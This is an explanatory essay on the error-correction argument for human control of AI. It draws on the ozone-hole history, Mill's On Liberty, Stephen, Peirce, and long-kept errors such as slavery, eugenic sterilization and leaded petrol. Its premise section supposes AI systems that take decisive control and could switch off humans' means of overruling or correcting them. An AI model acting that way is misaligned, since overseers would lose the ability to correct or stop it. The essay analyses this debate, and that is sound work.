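# Open societies and the correction of error as a reason to keep humans in control of AI

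## What the argument says

The argument from error correction is one reason people give for keeping humans in control of artificial intelligence (AI). It starts from the observation that every society makes mistakes, some of them terrible, and that societies differ in how well they find and fix them. John Stuart Mill defended free discussion on these grounds in 1859, Karl Popper did the same for democracy in 1945, and the physicist David Deutsch has since extended the idea to science and progress as a whole. Applied to AI, the argument is roughly that free inquiry, criticism, elections and science let people notice their mistakes and change course, and that a future run by AI systems might have no equivalent.

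Error correction here means finding a mistake in a belief, policy or institution and changing it. That takes five steps: someone has to notice the error, be able to say so, get the claim tested and get a decision to change, and the change has to come while it can still undo the harm. A society can fail at any of these. The damage to the ozone layer is a useful case because all five steps eventually happened but some went badly at first.

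### The ozone hole

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers once put in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy that ozone. Nobody knew this in 1973, when James Lovelock and colleagues found that the air still held nearly all of the two main CFCs ever produced. *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants*, a history of cooling chemicals, quotes them as writing that the gases posed "no conceivable hazard". A year later two chemists, Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, worked out that the gases would end up in the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and the freed chlorine sets off a chain reaction that turns ozone into ordinary oxygen.

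Their paper in *Nature* went almost unnoticed, Rowland (1987) recalled, until the American Chemical Society organised a press conference that autumn. National coverage followed, and by late October the US National Academy of Sciences had hastily convened a five-member panel that included Rowland. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) describes how the aerosol industry fought back with full-page newspaper advertisements against the science, blacklisting, and a trade magazine that suggested the two chemists were Soviet agents. But the chemists could keep talking, consumers could boycott, and a few companies broke with the industry and advertised CFC-free sprays. By the time the United States banned non-essential CFC aerosols in 1978, almost every American firm had already switched. Most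 of Europe carried on as before, as did refrigerator makers everywhere. In 1982 the National Academy expected continued production to eventually destroy 5 to 7 percent of the world's ozone, and the public lost interest.

The ozone hole was found where theorists were not looking. At the British Antarctic Survey, a young physicist named Jonathan Shanklin was working through a backlog of handwritten ozone readings from Halley station in Antarctica. According to *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, an account from UKRI, Britain's public research funder, Shanklin wanted to reassure visitors at an open day that spray cans and Concorde were harmless, so he compared that year's figures with those from a decade earlier. He expected them to match, but they didn't. By 1984 the spring ozone layer over Halley was only about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades. Shanklin, Joe Farman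 and Brian Gardiner published the result in May 1985.

Other people had the same evidence. Japanese scientists had reported low ozone readings in 1984 without grasping what they meant. A NASA satellite had also recorded very low values, which the agency's software flagged as suspect. The NASA team noticed the flags in August 1984, when it began processing the October 1983 data. The climate science blog RealClimate shows that the popular story, in which the software threw the values away and nobody looked, is only partly true. The team then checked the satellite data against the ground station at the South Pole, which reported normal ozone. The station's figures were wrong because its staff had read the wrong channels on their instrument, and this error delayed the NASA team's discovery of the much larger problem of ozone loss.

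The outcome probably didn't depend on Shanklin's backlog alone, because several groups were measuring Antarctic ozone. UKRI, however, cites an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that the treaty would have come five to ten years later without the British discovery. But RealClimate expects that NASA, the South Pole group or the Japanese would have raised the alarm soon enough. That view looks better supported, since the NASA team had already submitted a conference abstract on the low readings in December 1984.

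Even so, people noticed the damage to the ozone layer late. In *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s*, Guan, Santer and colleagues (2026) used climate and chemistry models to estimate when modern satellites could first have distinguished human damage from natural variation. They found that this would have been possible in 1957, in the upper stratosphere over the tropics. The main cause at that point was carbon tetrachloride, an industrial solvent that was widely used decades before CFCs.

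Testing took two more years. In 1985, a change in air currents and an effect of the solar cycle were still credible alternatives to chlorine. A NASA airborne experiment in 1987 showed that chlorine was the cause. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit CFCs. Eight days later, Rowland still described the exact chemistry of the Antarctic loss as under intensive investigation. The five steps overlap in practice, and a society that finished each before starting the next would often act too late.

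The Montreal Protocol's first limits on ozone-depleting chemicals were modest, but the treaty required regular reviews, and its members strengthened it with five amendments and six adjustments between 1990 and 2016. Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara (2020), in *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy*, regard this willingness to revise as central to the treaty's success. They estimate the benefit at more than 250 million cases of skin cancer averted by the end of the century. The reviews also helped members correct mistakes in the remedy itself. For a minority of uses, industry had switched to hydrofluorocarbons, which do little harm to the ozone layer but are potent greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the members agreed to cut those too.

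The ozone layer is recovering slowly because CFCs stay in the air for fifty years or more. The 2022 international assessment, as reported in Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day*, projects that ozone over Antarctica will return to 1980 levels by 2066. That is 92 years after the first warning, in what is probably the best-known success of its kind. The size of the hole in a single year is weak evidence about the recovery. The 2025 hole was among the smallest in decades, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026), while the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. The US atmospheric agency (NOAA, 2026) attributes the 2026 hole's size to unusual weather and reports that it would have been one to two million square miles larger with the chemical levels of 2000.

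A correction also has to be maintained. After 2012, scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. Eastern China accounted for about 60 percent of the increase, according to *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021*, and Shanklin credits the Chinese government with stopping it. The treaty relies on countries to report their own violations, so it took independent measurements of the air to expose this one. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports that the network of ground stations tracking the ozone layer is now shrinking.

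### The terms

Fallibilism is the view that any belief, however well supported, may turn out to be wrong. Deutsch remarks in *Why It's Good To Be Wrong* (Nautilus, 2013) that people seldom contradict this in the abstract, but that few have ever seriously believed it. Lovelock's group, for example, was competent and made a correct measurement, but drew a confident conclusion that lasted a year. If no source is safe from error, the useful question is the one Popper asked, "How can we hope to detect and eliminate error?"

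In an open society, people may criticise beliefs, policies and rulers, and can change them peacefully. Popper contrasted this with the closed society, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes as marked by rigid class hierarchy, conformity to custom and uncritical deference to authority. Real countries fall somewhere between the two.

Under human control, humans can overrule, replace or switch off the AI systems that act for them. In an AI-assisted society, humans hold formal authority but rely on AI for much of their research, advice and administration. In an AI-directed future, AI systems make the decisive choices and humans cannot overrule them. In an AI-assisted version of the ozone story, AI systems would process the satellite readings, weigh the rival explanations and draft the treaty, and ministers would decide whether to sign it. In an AI-directed version,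 AI systems would set the limits on CFCs and no minister could change them. The boundary between the two is less clear than these definitions suggest, because ministers who never understand the advice well enough to reject it have little real authority.

### The premises

With those terms, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whoever directs the future will make serious mistakes.
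2. Open human societies have mechanisms that find and fix mistakes.
3. An AI-directed future would lack those mechanisms, or the AI systems could switch them off.
4. So humans should keep control.

Fallibilism supports the first premise but does not fully establish it, because "may be wrong" is weaker than "will make serious mistakes". The stronger claim follows if one adds that whoever directs the future will make a great many decisions, with large effects, in situations nobody has met before. The premise also has to cover AI systems, however capable, since an AI that made no serious mistakes would have little need of correction. Deutsch argues that a doctor's greater knowledge is no reason to defer, and that people should instead ask whether they have tried hard enough to find the errors in the doctor's idea. Readers who accept this will probably apply it to a machine that knows more than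 any doctor, but readers who think it sensible to trust the better-informed party, as more likely to be right, will not. For the second group, the relevant evidence is how often advanced AI systems go wrong on questions that nobody can quickly check.

The evidence for the second premise is historical, and one success is a poor sample of that history. The ozone problem was unusually easy to correct. Solomon and colleagues list explanations that others have offered for the treaty's success, including a manageable number of sources and profitable substitutes. Shanklin adds that scientists could show politicians a picture of the hole, and that the word "cancer" made it a public health issue. Most errors lack these advantages. A fair test would have to include the errors that open societies kept for generations and the ones they fixed too late for the victims. Even that test would leave out the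 errors nobody has noticed yet, which historians can't count.

The third premise claims both that an AI-directed future would lack the means of correction and that AI systems could switch those means off even if they existed at the start. The first claim is doubtful for some of the five steps. Machines might well be better at noticing problems. NASA's October 1983 readings sat for ten months before processing began, and software that compared every station with every satellite would have shortened the wait. Testing could improve as well. But in an AI-directed future humans have, by definition, lost the decision to change, so correction would depend on whether the AI systems would change course when they are wrong. The second claim is about power. The relevant evidence is how AI systems behave when people try to overrule them, and how institutions behave once they no longer need the people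 they serve. Nobody has lived in an AI-directed future, so all the evidence for the third premise is indirect. People who accept the other two premises are most likely to disagree about this one.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not automatically follow. Suppose that over a century humans make 100 serious mistakes and fix 80 of them, while AI systems make 10 and fix none. The humans are left with 20 uncorrected errors and the AI systems with 10, so on a simple count the humans did worse, and they also suffered the other 80 until they fixed them. A defender of the argument has to explain why this count is misleading. The usual reason is that errors differ in size and that an uncorrected one can keep growing, as the ozone loss did, or can remove the chance to choose again. That reply relies on option value, the value of keeping a choice open because one may learn something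 before making it, and it needs its own defence.

### Two claims that are easy to confuse

People who make this argument sometimes claim that open societies correct their errors better than closed ones do. Researchers can test this by comparing countries. The ozone case partly supports the claim. The early steps depended on freedoms that closed societies restrict. It is hard to picture a closed society letting two chemists call a press conference and urge a boycott of a major industry. The later steps depended less on those freedoms, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations, including dictatorships, had ratified the treaty.

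Others make the stronger claim that only human civilization can correct itself, so nothing could replace it. This is much harder to support. Human civilization is the only one we can study, but we can't infer from that what AI systems could do. The claim also fits poorly with Popper's own history, in which the first open society appeared in Athens in the fifth century BCE. If humans lived without such institutions for most of their past and then built them, the capacity for self-correction seems to belong to the institutions at least as much as to the species. Defenders of the claim therefore need to explain why AI systems could not build them too. Deutsch's views on static societies and thinking machines are directly relevant to that question.

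The comparative claim can be true even if the uniqueness claim is false, but it only compares human societies with one another. On its own, it supports a free press and fair elections. It supports a conclusion about AI only when combined with the third premise.

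## Mill in 1859 on free discussion

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill devoted a chapter to the freedom to hold and discuss opinions. Earlier writers had defended a free press as a protection against tyrants. Mill thought they had won that argument, so he took a harder case, in which a government agrees completely with its people and silences a single dissenter with their full support. He considered this just as illegitimate as censorship by a tyrant. He based his case on consequences rather than on any abstract right. He argued that silencing a dissenter most harms those who disagree with the dissenter, including people not yet born, because they lose the chance to exchange an error for a truth.

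### The four grounds

Mill's first argument for free discussion is that the silenced opinion may be true. Censors are usually sure that it is false, but Mill wrote that "All silencing of discussion is an assumption of infallibility." He objected to deciding a question for other people without letting them hear the other side, not to feeling certain. He complained that everyone admits to being fallible but hardly anyone takes precautions against it. Deutsch was still saying something close to this in 2013. Mill's most striking example is the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, who persecuted Christians out of a sense of duty because he believed that the old religion held society together. Since the emperor was wise, gentle and sincere, a modern censor has to claim to be a better judge than he was.

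An opinion can also be mostly wrong and still contain something the majority has missed. Mill thought this was the most common case. His example was Rousseau, who attacked modern civilisation in the eighteenth century, when nearly all educated people admired it. Mill judged that these admirers were nearer the truth than Rousseau, but had forgotten the worth of a simple life and the hypocrisy of polite society. A censor who banned opinions that were mostly wrong would have silenced Rousseau and suppressed these valid points too.

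The other two grounds apply even when the majority is entirely right. If nobody contests a true opinion, most people come to hold it as "a dead dogma, not a living truth", without knowing the reasons for it. Mill made an exception for mathematics, where nothing can be said for the wrong side. In morals and politics, however, most of the argument for an opinion consists of answering rival views, and he thought people had to hear those views from someone who really believed them. A belief held without reasons may also give way to the first bad argument. The fourth ground is that the opinion's meaning fades. Mill's example was the Christians of his day, who sincerely affirmed that the poor are blessed and that one should not judge others, but took their standards of conduct from their class and country.

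These last two grounds do not depend on anyone being wrong, which makes them unusual in the debate about AI. The first two would not apply to an AI system that never erred, but people who took all their conclusions from it would still hold them as dead dogma. In his next chapter Mill imagined automatons that could build houses, fight battles and try legal cases, and he thought it would be a considerable loss to exchange human beings for them. He cared about what people become by making their own choices as well as about the work they do. This is a reason for human control that has little to do with correcting errors.

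### Why experience needs discussion

Mill's four grounds rest on a claim that human errors are "corrigible", meaning that people can correct them through discussion and experience. He reckoned that on any question that is not self-evident, 99 people in 100 cannot judge it at all, and the hundredth is good only by comparison. He thought the ability to correct errors explained why rational opinions and conduct still seem, on the whole, to prevail. Experience alone is not enough, because "Very few facts are able to tell their own story". The Japanese ozone readings of 1984 are an example of facts that needed interpretation.

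This is a fairly loose inference. Mill argued that rational conduct must prevail, since otherwise human affairs would always have been almost desperate, and that people's ability to correct their errors must be the cause. He did not count how many errors people had corrected and how many they had kept. Readers who think human affairs often have been desperate will find the argument less convincing. The claim is also conditional, because he thought human judgment should be relied on only when "the means of setting it right are kept constantly at hand". He located the capacity for correction in the human mind, but he was explaining how humans manage to be right at all and had no other kind of mind to compare them with, so his argument does little to support the view that only human civilization can correct itself.

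Mill was less hopeful about debate than his reputation suggests. He conceded that free discussion often makes partisans worse, because they reject a truth more violently when an opponent states it. It mainly benefits calmer bystanders who listen to both sides. In a society with few such bystanders, free speech would do much less to correct mistakes.

### Must governments not act on their best opinion?

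Mill himself raised the most obvious objection, which is that governments act on fallible judgment all the time. They have levied bad taxes and fought unjust wars, yet nobody concludes that they should levy no taxes and fight no wars. So, the objection goes, a government that has done its honest best and believes a doctrine is dangerous should act on that opinion too.

Mill replies that suppressing criticism of an opinion removes the reason for trusting it. A government may act on a belief that everyone has had the chance to refute and nobody has refuted, but it loses this justification once it forbids refutation. For example, people who pay a bad tax can complain, publish its effects and press for repeal. If the government bans criticism of the tax, it will go on collecting it with no good way of learning that it was a mistake. On this view, governments can act decisively while accepting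 that they may be wrong, as they did with the Montreal Protocol.

Some of Mill's contemporaries defended censorship by arguing that certain beliefs are so useful to society that governments should protect them whether or not they are true. Mill answered that the usefulness of a belief is also a matter of opinion, and needs discussion as much as the belief itself.

The reply is very strong against broad censorship but weaker against narrow restrictions. If a law bans one kind of statement but leaves everyone free to criticize the law, society can still discover that the ban was a mistake. This is harder, though, because the people who know the banned view best cannot argue for it openly. Fallibilism is therefore a strong reason to keep restrictions open to criticism, but it does not fully support Mill's conclusion that there should be hardly any.

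### Persecution often works

Mill called the belief that truth always triumphs over persecution "a piece of idle sentimentality". He wrote that the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and the authorities put it down each time. Even after Luther, persecutors rooted out Protestantism in Spain, Italy and Flanders, and would probably have done so in England if Queen Mary had lived or Queen Elizabeth had died. Christianity survived in Rome only because the persecutions were short and far apart. Truth's one advantage, Mill thought, is that over the ages someone will usually rediscover it, until it reappears at a time when its enemies are too weak or distracted to stop it.

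Mill overstated part of his case. He claimed that persecution has always succeeded except where the heretics were too strong, which is close to circular, since the usual evidence of their strength is that they survived. His cases are also religious, so nobody can show that the losing side was right. But they do show that force can stop an idea from spreading, whether or not it is true, and this weakens the claim that free societies reliably correct themselves. Such societies may correct their errors while they stay free, but the truth of an idea does not keep them free. Mill expected suppressed truths to be rediscovered, but that requires a later period in which the persecutors have lost control. A regime that never weakened would prevent this, which is part of what worries people about AI systems that humans could not switch off.

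Mill did not think legal freedom was enough. In 1857 a Cornish court sentenced a man named Thomas Pooley to 21 months in prison for offensive words about Christianity, some of which he had written on a gate. The Crown pardoned him that December. Mill regarded such sentences as a smaller problem in England than social pressure. Most people depend on the goodwill of others for their income, so employers and neighbours can silence them about as well as a judge can. This kind of intolerance kills nobody, but dissenters keep their views to themselves, and bad heresies survive along with good ones because nobody tests them. A country can therefore have a free press and still fail at the second step of correction, which is speaking up.

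### The people he left out

Mill thought a newspaper should be free to print that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the state could punish someone for saying it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. His principle also excluded children and societies whose people had not yet "become capable of being improved by free and equal discussion". He considered despotism legitimate for those he called barbarians, provided that the ruler aimed to improve them and succeeded. He did not list the peoples he meant, but one of his two model despots was Akbar, an emperor of India, and Mill had spent his career helping a British company govern Indians who had not chosen it.

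Mill's exclusion of peoples who supposedly cannot yet learn from discussion fails his own test. The claim that they cannot is an opinion, and the rulers who hold it benefit from it and need not listen to anyone who disputes it. Whether the people have improved is also a matter of opinion, and the rulers decide that too. In a footnote, Mill sharply criticized British intolerance in India, attacking a government minister who wanted religious toleration there to cover only Christians. But he did not apply the same suspicion to the idea of ruling people for their own good.

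So someone can hold that everybody is fallible and still dismiss some people's criticism. The same exception could be used to justify rule by a very capable AI system. If humans were too slow or too ignorant to learn much from discussion with it, then by Mill's reasoning they should obey a benevolent despot, "if they are so fortunate as to find one". Anyone who uses his argument to defend human control has to drop the exception and accept that judgments about who is competent are fallible too.

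### Stephen's reply

James Fitzjames Stephen, a lawyer who had recently held a senior legal post in the government of India, answered Mill in *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873). He thought the question was badly framed. If "liberty" has a definite meaning, Stephen wrote, almost no general statement about it is true, and nobody can call it simply good or bad. Liberty Fund's *Stephen’s Critique of Mill’s Idea of Liberty* (1993), the foreword to a modern edition, quotes his comparison with a hole in a water pipe. Nobody can say how large the hole should be or where it should go without knowing about water, pipes, and what the water is for. Stephen valued liberty where it served the well-being of society, and he wanted people to weigh compulsion against liberty case by case.

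Stephen's view is close to Mill's in that both men judged by consequences, but they disagreed about whether the consequences support a general rule. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *Review of Fitzjames Stephen, Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873), was mostly unflattering about the book but granted that Stephen had found the right arguments against *On Liberty*. Mill's own exceptions support Stephen's side, because in punishing the speaker outside the corn dealer's house and approving of Akbar, Mill was already judging case by case.

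On opinions, though, Mill has the stronger argument. People who weigh case by case will sometimes weigh wrongly, and they need critics to tell them so. Silencing critics differs from a decision about taxes or drains because it removes the people who could point out that the decision was wrong. Stephen's method therefore works best in a society that already has free discussion, though he would not make free discussion a rule.

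Mill and Stephen also differed over social pressure. As Liberty Fund presents him, Stephen believed that fear of the neighbours' disapproval restrains far more conduct than the criminal law does, and that no society, free or otherwise, could exist without such restraints. Mill thought the same fear was mainly what kept English dissenters quiet. They could both be right, since neighbours who disapprove of cruelty will often disapprove of unpopular truths too, and it is hard to see how a society could keep only the first habit.

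### Peirce on settling opinion

In "The Fixation of Belief" (1877), the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce instead asked how people come to stop doubting. He argued that doubt is an irritation and inquiry is the struggle to get rid of it, so the sole object of inquiry is to settle opinion. He distinguished four ways of settling it.

The first is tenacity, which means holding on to what one already believes and avoiding anything that might disturb it. A friend once begged Peirce not to read a certain newspaper in case it changed his mind about free trade. Tenacity fails because people live together and notice that others hold different opinions, and that those opinions may be as good as their own.

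Authority solves that problem by force. The state or a church teaches one doctrine, keeps people ignorant of the alternatives and terrifies those who object. Peirce thought this method had worked for very long periods and would always govern most people. But no institution can regulate every opinion, and a few people will notice that those in other countries and centuries believed different things. They will realise that their own beliefs are an accident of upbringing and start to doubt them.

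In Peirce's third method, the a priori method, people talk freely, look at a question from different sides and settle on what seems agreeable to reason. Peirce thought this method more respectable than authority but no more successful. He argued that opinions formed this way follow fashion, as taste does, and that philosophers had swung between views for centuries without agreeing.

That description is uncomfortable for admirers of Mill because it sounds much like free discussion. Mill had argued that people need discussion to interpret experience, but Peirce argues that they must check the discussion against something outside it.

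The fourth method, science, supplies the check. It assumes that there are real things whose properties do not depend on what anyone thinks, and that anyone with enough experience and reasoning about them would reach the same conclusion. Peirce argues that science is superior because it is the only method that can be followed rightly or wrongly. Under authority, the only test of the state's verdict is what the state thinks, so the state can never find that it has applied the method badly. A scientist can, because more investigation may show that an earlier investigation went wrong. When the staff at the South Pole misread their ozone instrument, other scientists could find the mistake because the misreading did not change the amount of ozone overhead.

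Peirce saw that his case looked circular, since he assumed that real things exist to support a method that relies on that assumption. He replied that using the method had never given him cause to doubt it, which he could not say of the other methods, and that science had an excellent record of settling disputes. The first reply is reasonable but modest. The second depends on how scientists behave, because an error that they could find by checking will remain if nobody checks. Researchers have since measured how often published results hold up when the studies are repeated. Peirce wrote of "any man", but nothing in the method restricts it to humans, and a machine that could observe and reason might follow it too.

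Moral questions are harder for Peirce. In one of his examples, a man free to choose between monogamy and polygamy consults his conscience and decides that polygamy is wrong. Then he learns that Hindus are just as convinced that the way Christians treat women is immoral, and he sees that his own conviction came from accidental causes. Peirce proposed science as the way to settle such doubts, but named no observation that would settle this one. People may have little besides discussion to go on for questions like that, but slavery had educated defenders for generations in countries with a free press.

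## Errors that liberal societies kept for generations

Mill thought that people correct their errors through discussion and experience, but he never said how long this takes, and sometimes it takes generations. Slavery in the United States continued for 177 years after an early written protest, American states forcibly sterilized people for about 70 years, and leaded petrol was on sale somewhere in the world from 1923 to 2021. Critics spoke up near the start of all three, mostly in countries with elections and a lively press. Cases this long are not a representative sample, so they can't show how often open societies fail, but they do show where correction stalls.

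### Slavery

Enslaved people always knew that slavery was wrong. They ran away, rebelled and sometimes killed their owners, and the law treated all of this as crime. Traders loaded about 12.5 million people onto slave ships in Africa, and 10.7 million reached the Americas alive, according to the notes to William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022). In 1688 a few Quaker settlers in Germantown, near Philadelphia, drew up a petition against slavery, which other Quakers passed from one meeting to the next and then shelved. Philadelphia's Quakers, who acted sooner than almost anyone else, did not resolve to expel slaveholders until 1776.

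Ignorance explains little of this delay. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown describes a "conspiracy of silence" in the British Empire, where slavery benefited everyone except the slaves. People who thought about it could see that it was wrong, but they accepted it as the way the world worked. Brown compares this to how people now regard eating meat. Direct experience didn't necessarily help. John Newton was deeply religious and knew the facts of the slave trade from captaining slave ships, but according to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, he had no scruples about it until abolitionists began to challenge it seriously.

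The silence about slavery ended in the 1770s, when Britain and its American colonies quarrelled and each side blamed the other for the practice. In 1787 a small group in London began a campaign against the slave trade, and Parliament soon received many petitions. The London agent of Jamaica's planters was amazed that the petitioners complained of no injury to themselves. Parliament ended the trade in 1807 but did not free the people who were already enslaved.

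By then people had noticed the error, spoken up and argued it out at length, but the fourth step, getting a decision, took another 26 years. *The West India Interest and the Parliamentary Defence of Slavery, 1823-33* (Taylor, 2020) describes the House of Commons that first debated gradual abolition. Its leader, George Canning, steered it into resolutions that promised progress but changed nothing. The government's chief whip was also an agent for the slave colony of Demerara. Planters themselves had written the rules that ministers issued to soften slavery in Trinidad. Brown told the podcast 80,000 Hours that many in the elite found slavery horrible but also disliked the idea of the state confiscating property.

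The deadlock broke within two years. At Christmas 1831 some 60,000 enslaved people rose in Jamaica, and ministers began to fear that without emancipation they would lose the Caribbean to civil war. In 1832 the Reform Act abolished many "rotten boroughs", tiny constituencies that a patron could control, and the slave owners lost dozens of allies in the Commons. The reformers had other aims, but the House that met in 1833 was the first with a majority for abolition.

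Some of that majority may have been won over by the financial terms of abolition rather than the moral case for it. Leon-Ablan (2024), in *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire*, compared how members of Parliament voted with how many of their constituents owned slaves in colonies that had revolts. Members with more such constituents were more likely to vote for abolition. He suggests that revolts lowered the value of slaves and so made owners readier to give them up for compensation. This is good evidence that revolts mattered, but it doesn't show whether they would have worked without a campaign in London that had already proposed a buyout.

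Britain's 1833 Slavery Abolition Act covered 800,000 people, according to *Improper and Almost Rebellious Conduct*, a study of how enslaved people used the law. Parliament paid their owners £20 million, about 40 percent of the government's annual spending. The people who had been enslaved got no compensation, and most had to keep working for their former owners, largely unpaid, until 1838.

In the United States, the defenders of slavery had many votes, and the Constitution gave slave owners extra power by counting three-fifths of the slaves when it allotted seats in the House of Representatives. Southern postmasters stopped delivering abolitionist mail in 1835, and from 1836 to 1844 the House refused to discuss petitions against slavery. So on this subject, half the country was not an open society. The number of slaves grew to 4 million before the Civil War, which killed about 700,000 soldiers.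 The Thirteenth Amendment ended slavery in December 1865.

In 1833, only a small minority of people in Britain could vote, while nearly all white American men could. Yet Britain abolished slavery 32 years earlier than the United States, and by an ordinary act of Parliament. Brown attributes this to how easy it is to oppose something that doesn't involve you. British petitioners had little to lose from abolition, while Southern voters thought it would cost them everything.

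### Whether abolition had to happen

Mill's claim holds up well if free argument was bound to end slavery, but much less well if abolition needed a lucky accident. Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006) is the best-known case for the accident. Brown argues that the American Revolution made opposing slavery useful to several groups at once, from Quakers to evangelicals who wanted to make piety fashionable. Without the Revolution, he thinks, the silence about slavery could have continued.

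Brown's claim varies a little in strength. He told 80,000 Hours that the changes of the nineteenth century were "very unlikely", given the state of the world in the eighteenth. He thought luck mattered most in getting a movement started, because once one existed, some law against slavery became far more probable. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he claims only that today's consensus against slavery was not inevitable.

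MacAskill used Brown's argument to show that moral progress is not automatic, and that values which happen to win at the right moment can last for a very long time. Wyman-McCarthy (2023), in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, points out that Brown's account of the luck involved stresses the unusual moment, while MacAskill's stresses the choices of activists. Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, objects that MacAskill credits moral change with what was achieved by revolution, war and "the buying off of slaveowners". This objection is largely fair. MacAskill's endnotes credit the revolts in Haiti, Demerara and Jamaica, but mainly for helping the cause in Britain.

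An older, rival explanation of abolition is economic. In 1944 the Trinidadian historian Eric Williams argued that Britain abolished slavery when it stopped being profitable. Most specialists now reject the crude version of this argument, because slavery was still profitable in much of the Caribbean, and Brown knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave it up for lack of profit. *Structural Transformation and Value Change* (Figueroa and Fouka, 2023) offers a better version, in which industry shifted power towards people with different values and little stake in slavery. That makes abolition look less accidental, but it gives industry much of the credit that Mill would have given to debate.

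Nobody is likely to settle this, because most other countries abolished slavery under British pressure or after the British example, which leaves one large wave of abolition and no separate case to compare it with. On any of these accounts, free discussion was not enough by itself, since Britons had been free to denounce slavery for generations before many of them did.

### Forced sterilization

Unlike slavery, an ancient practice that liberal societies inherited, forced sterilization was new, and well-educated people in democracies adopted it as progress. It was part of eugenics, the project of improving the human stock by controlling who has children. Indiana passed the first sterilization law in 1907, two years after the governor of Pennsylvania vetoed a similar bill. The documents in Teaching American History's *Chapter 19* illustrate the support for eugenics. A leading psychologist called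 it a new creed in 1911, and the *New York Times* ran an item headed "Pastors for Eugenics" in 1913.

The Supreme Court upheld Virginia's forced sterilization law in 1927 by eight votes to one. The case concerned Carrie Buck, a young woman in a state institution. Officials had labelled her, her mother and her baby daughter feeble-minded, and Holmes (1927) wrote in *Buck v. Bell*, "Three generations of imbeciles are enough." He reasoned that a state that can send its best citizens to die in war can ask a smaller sacrifice of people who drain its strength.

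Oliver Wendell Holmes supported open debate and knew the fallibilist argument well. He had belonged to the same discussion club as Peirce in the 1870s, and in 1919 he wrote one of the most famous defences of free speech in American law, on the ground that time has upset many firmly held beliefs. Yet he did not apply that argument to Carrie Buck, whose forced sterilisation he voted to uphold in 1927.

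The factual claims in the case were also wrong. Buck said that a relative of her foster parents had raped her, and the family had her committed when she became pregnant. Her daughter later made the honour roll at school. Buck's lawyer, a former board member of the institution that wanted to sterilize her, called no witnesses. So although the case reached the highest court in the country, the third step, testing, barely took place.

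Anyone could also have checked the arithmetic behind eugenic sterilization. Suppose a condition affects one person in 100 and is recessive, meaning that a child develops it only after inheriting the gene from both parents. Then about 18 people in 100 are healthy carriers, and they hold 90 percent of the copies of the gene. If a state sterilizes every affected person in each generation, the gene's frequency falls from q to q/(1 + nq) after n generations. Here q starts at 0.1, so reducing the condition from one case in 100 people to one in 1,000 takes 22 generations, or about 600 years. The British geneticist Reginald Punnett published this kind of calculation in 1917. But Punnett was a eugenicist himself and concluded that the carriers were the real problem, so his criticism of the method did little to change the goal.

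According to a modern introduction to Holmes's opinion, 31 states had sterilization programs, and almost 70,000 people were sterilized, about 20,000 of them in California. BioEdge's *Buck v Bell, one of the Supreme Court’s worst mistakes* notes that Nazi Germany modelled harsher laws on the American ones. The Nazi example did not end the practice in the United States. North Carolina carried out most of its sterilizations after 1945 and kept its program until 1977. The programs faded as lawyers, civil rights groups and patients' advocates began to take up the victims' cases. The Supreme Court has never formally overruled *Buck v. Bell*.

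Sweden, a country of 7 or 8 million people, sterilized about 63,000 between 1935 and 1975. More than nine in ten were women. Its parliament had founded a state institute for race biology in 1922, and social democrats such as Alva and Gunnar Myrdal, who helped design the welfare state, supported sterilization as part of social reform. Many operations were voluntary, but many others were only formally so, because officials could make sterilization a condition of an abortion or of leaving an institution. Few Swedes discussed this until 1997, 22 years after the law ended, when a free press prompted the kind of correction Mill hoped for. The journalist Maciej Zaremba wrote about the sterilizations in the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter*, the government appointed a commission, and from 1999 the state paid 175,000 kronor to each victim who qualified.

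### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped car engines from knocking. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous. In 1922, before leaded gasoline went on sale, a scientist at the US Public Health Service warned of a serious danger to public health. In October 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery went mad and died, and several cities and states banned the fuel.

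The government called a conference in May 1925. An oil executive described the additive as an apparent gift of God, while the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so slowly that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public noticed. A committee of scientists then spent seven months investigating. It examined 252 men and found no good reason for a ban, but warned that harm might still appear after longer exposure. The committee wanted the government to keep studying the matter, but the government largely left that to the industry.

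For the next forty years, Robert Kehoe produced most of the research, at a Cincinnati laboratory that depended on money from the companies that made and sold the additive. Kehoe was a careful experimenter. He found lead in everyone he tested, including villagers in Mexico who lived far from traffic, and inferred that it was natural and that the body could cope with it below a fairly high threshold. But the villagers ate from lead-glazed pottery. Without uncontaminated people for comparison, Kehoe could not tell whether the lead levels he considered normal were harmless.

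The challenge came from outside medicine. Clair Patterson, a geochemist in California, was measuring lead in rocks to work out the age of the Earth, but lead from the air kept contaminating his samples. He built one of the first ultra-clean laboratories to keep it out. He then found far more lead in surface seawater than in deep water, a sign that the lead was recent. In 1965 he argued that Americans carried roughly 100 times the natural amount of lead. Later work on Greenland ice showed that lead had risen more than 200-fold since ancient times, most steeply after 1940. Patterson lost his oil industry funding and a government contract, and a national panel on airborne lead left him out in 1971. He was able to continue because he had a university post and other sources of money.

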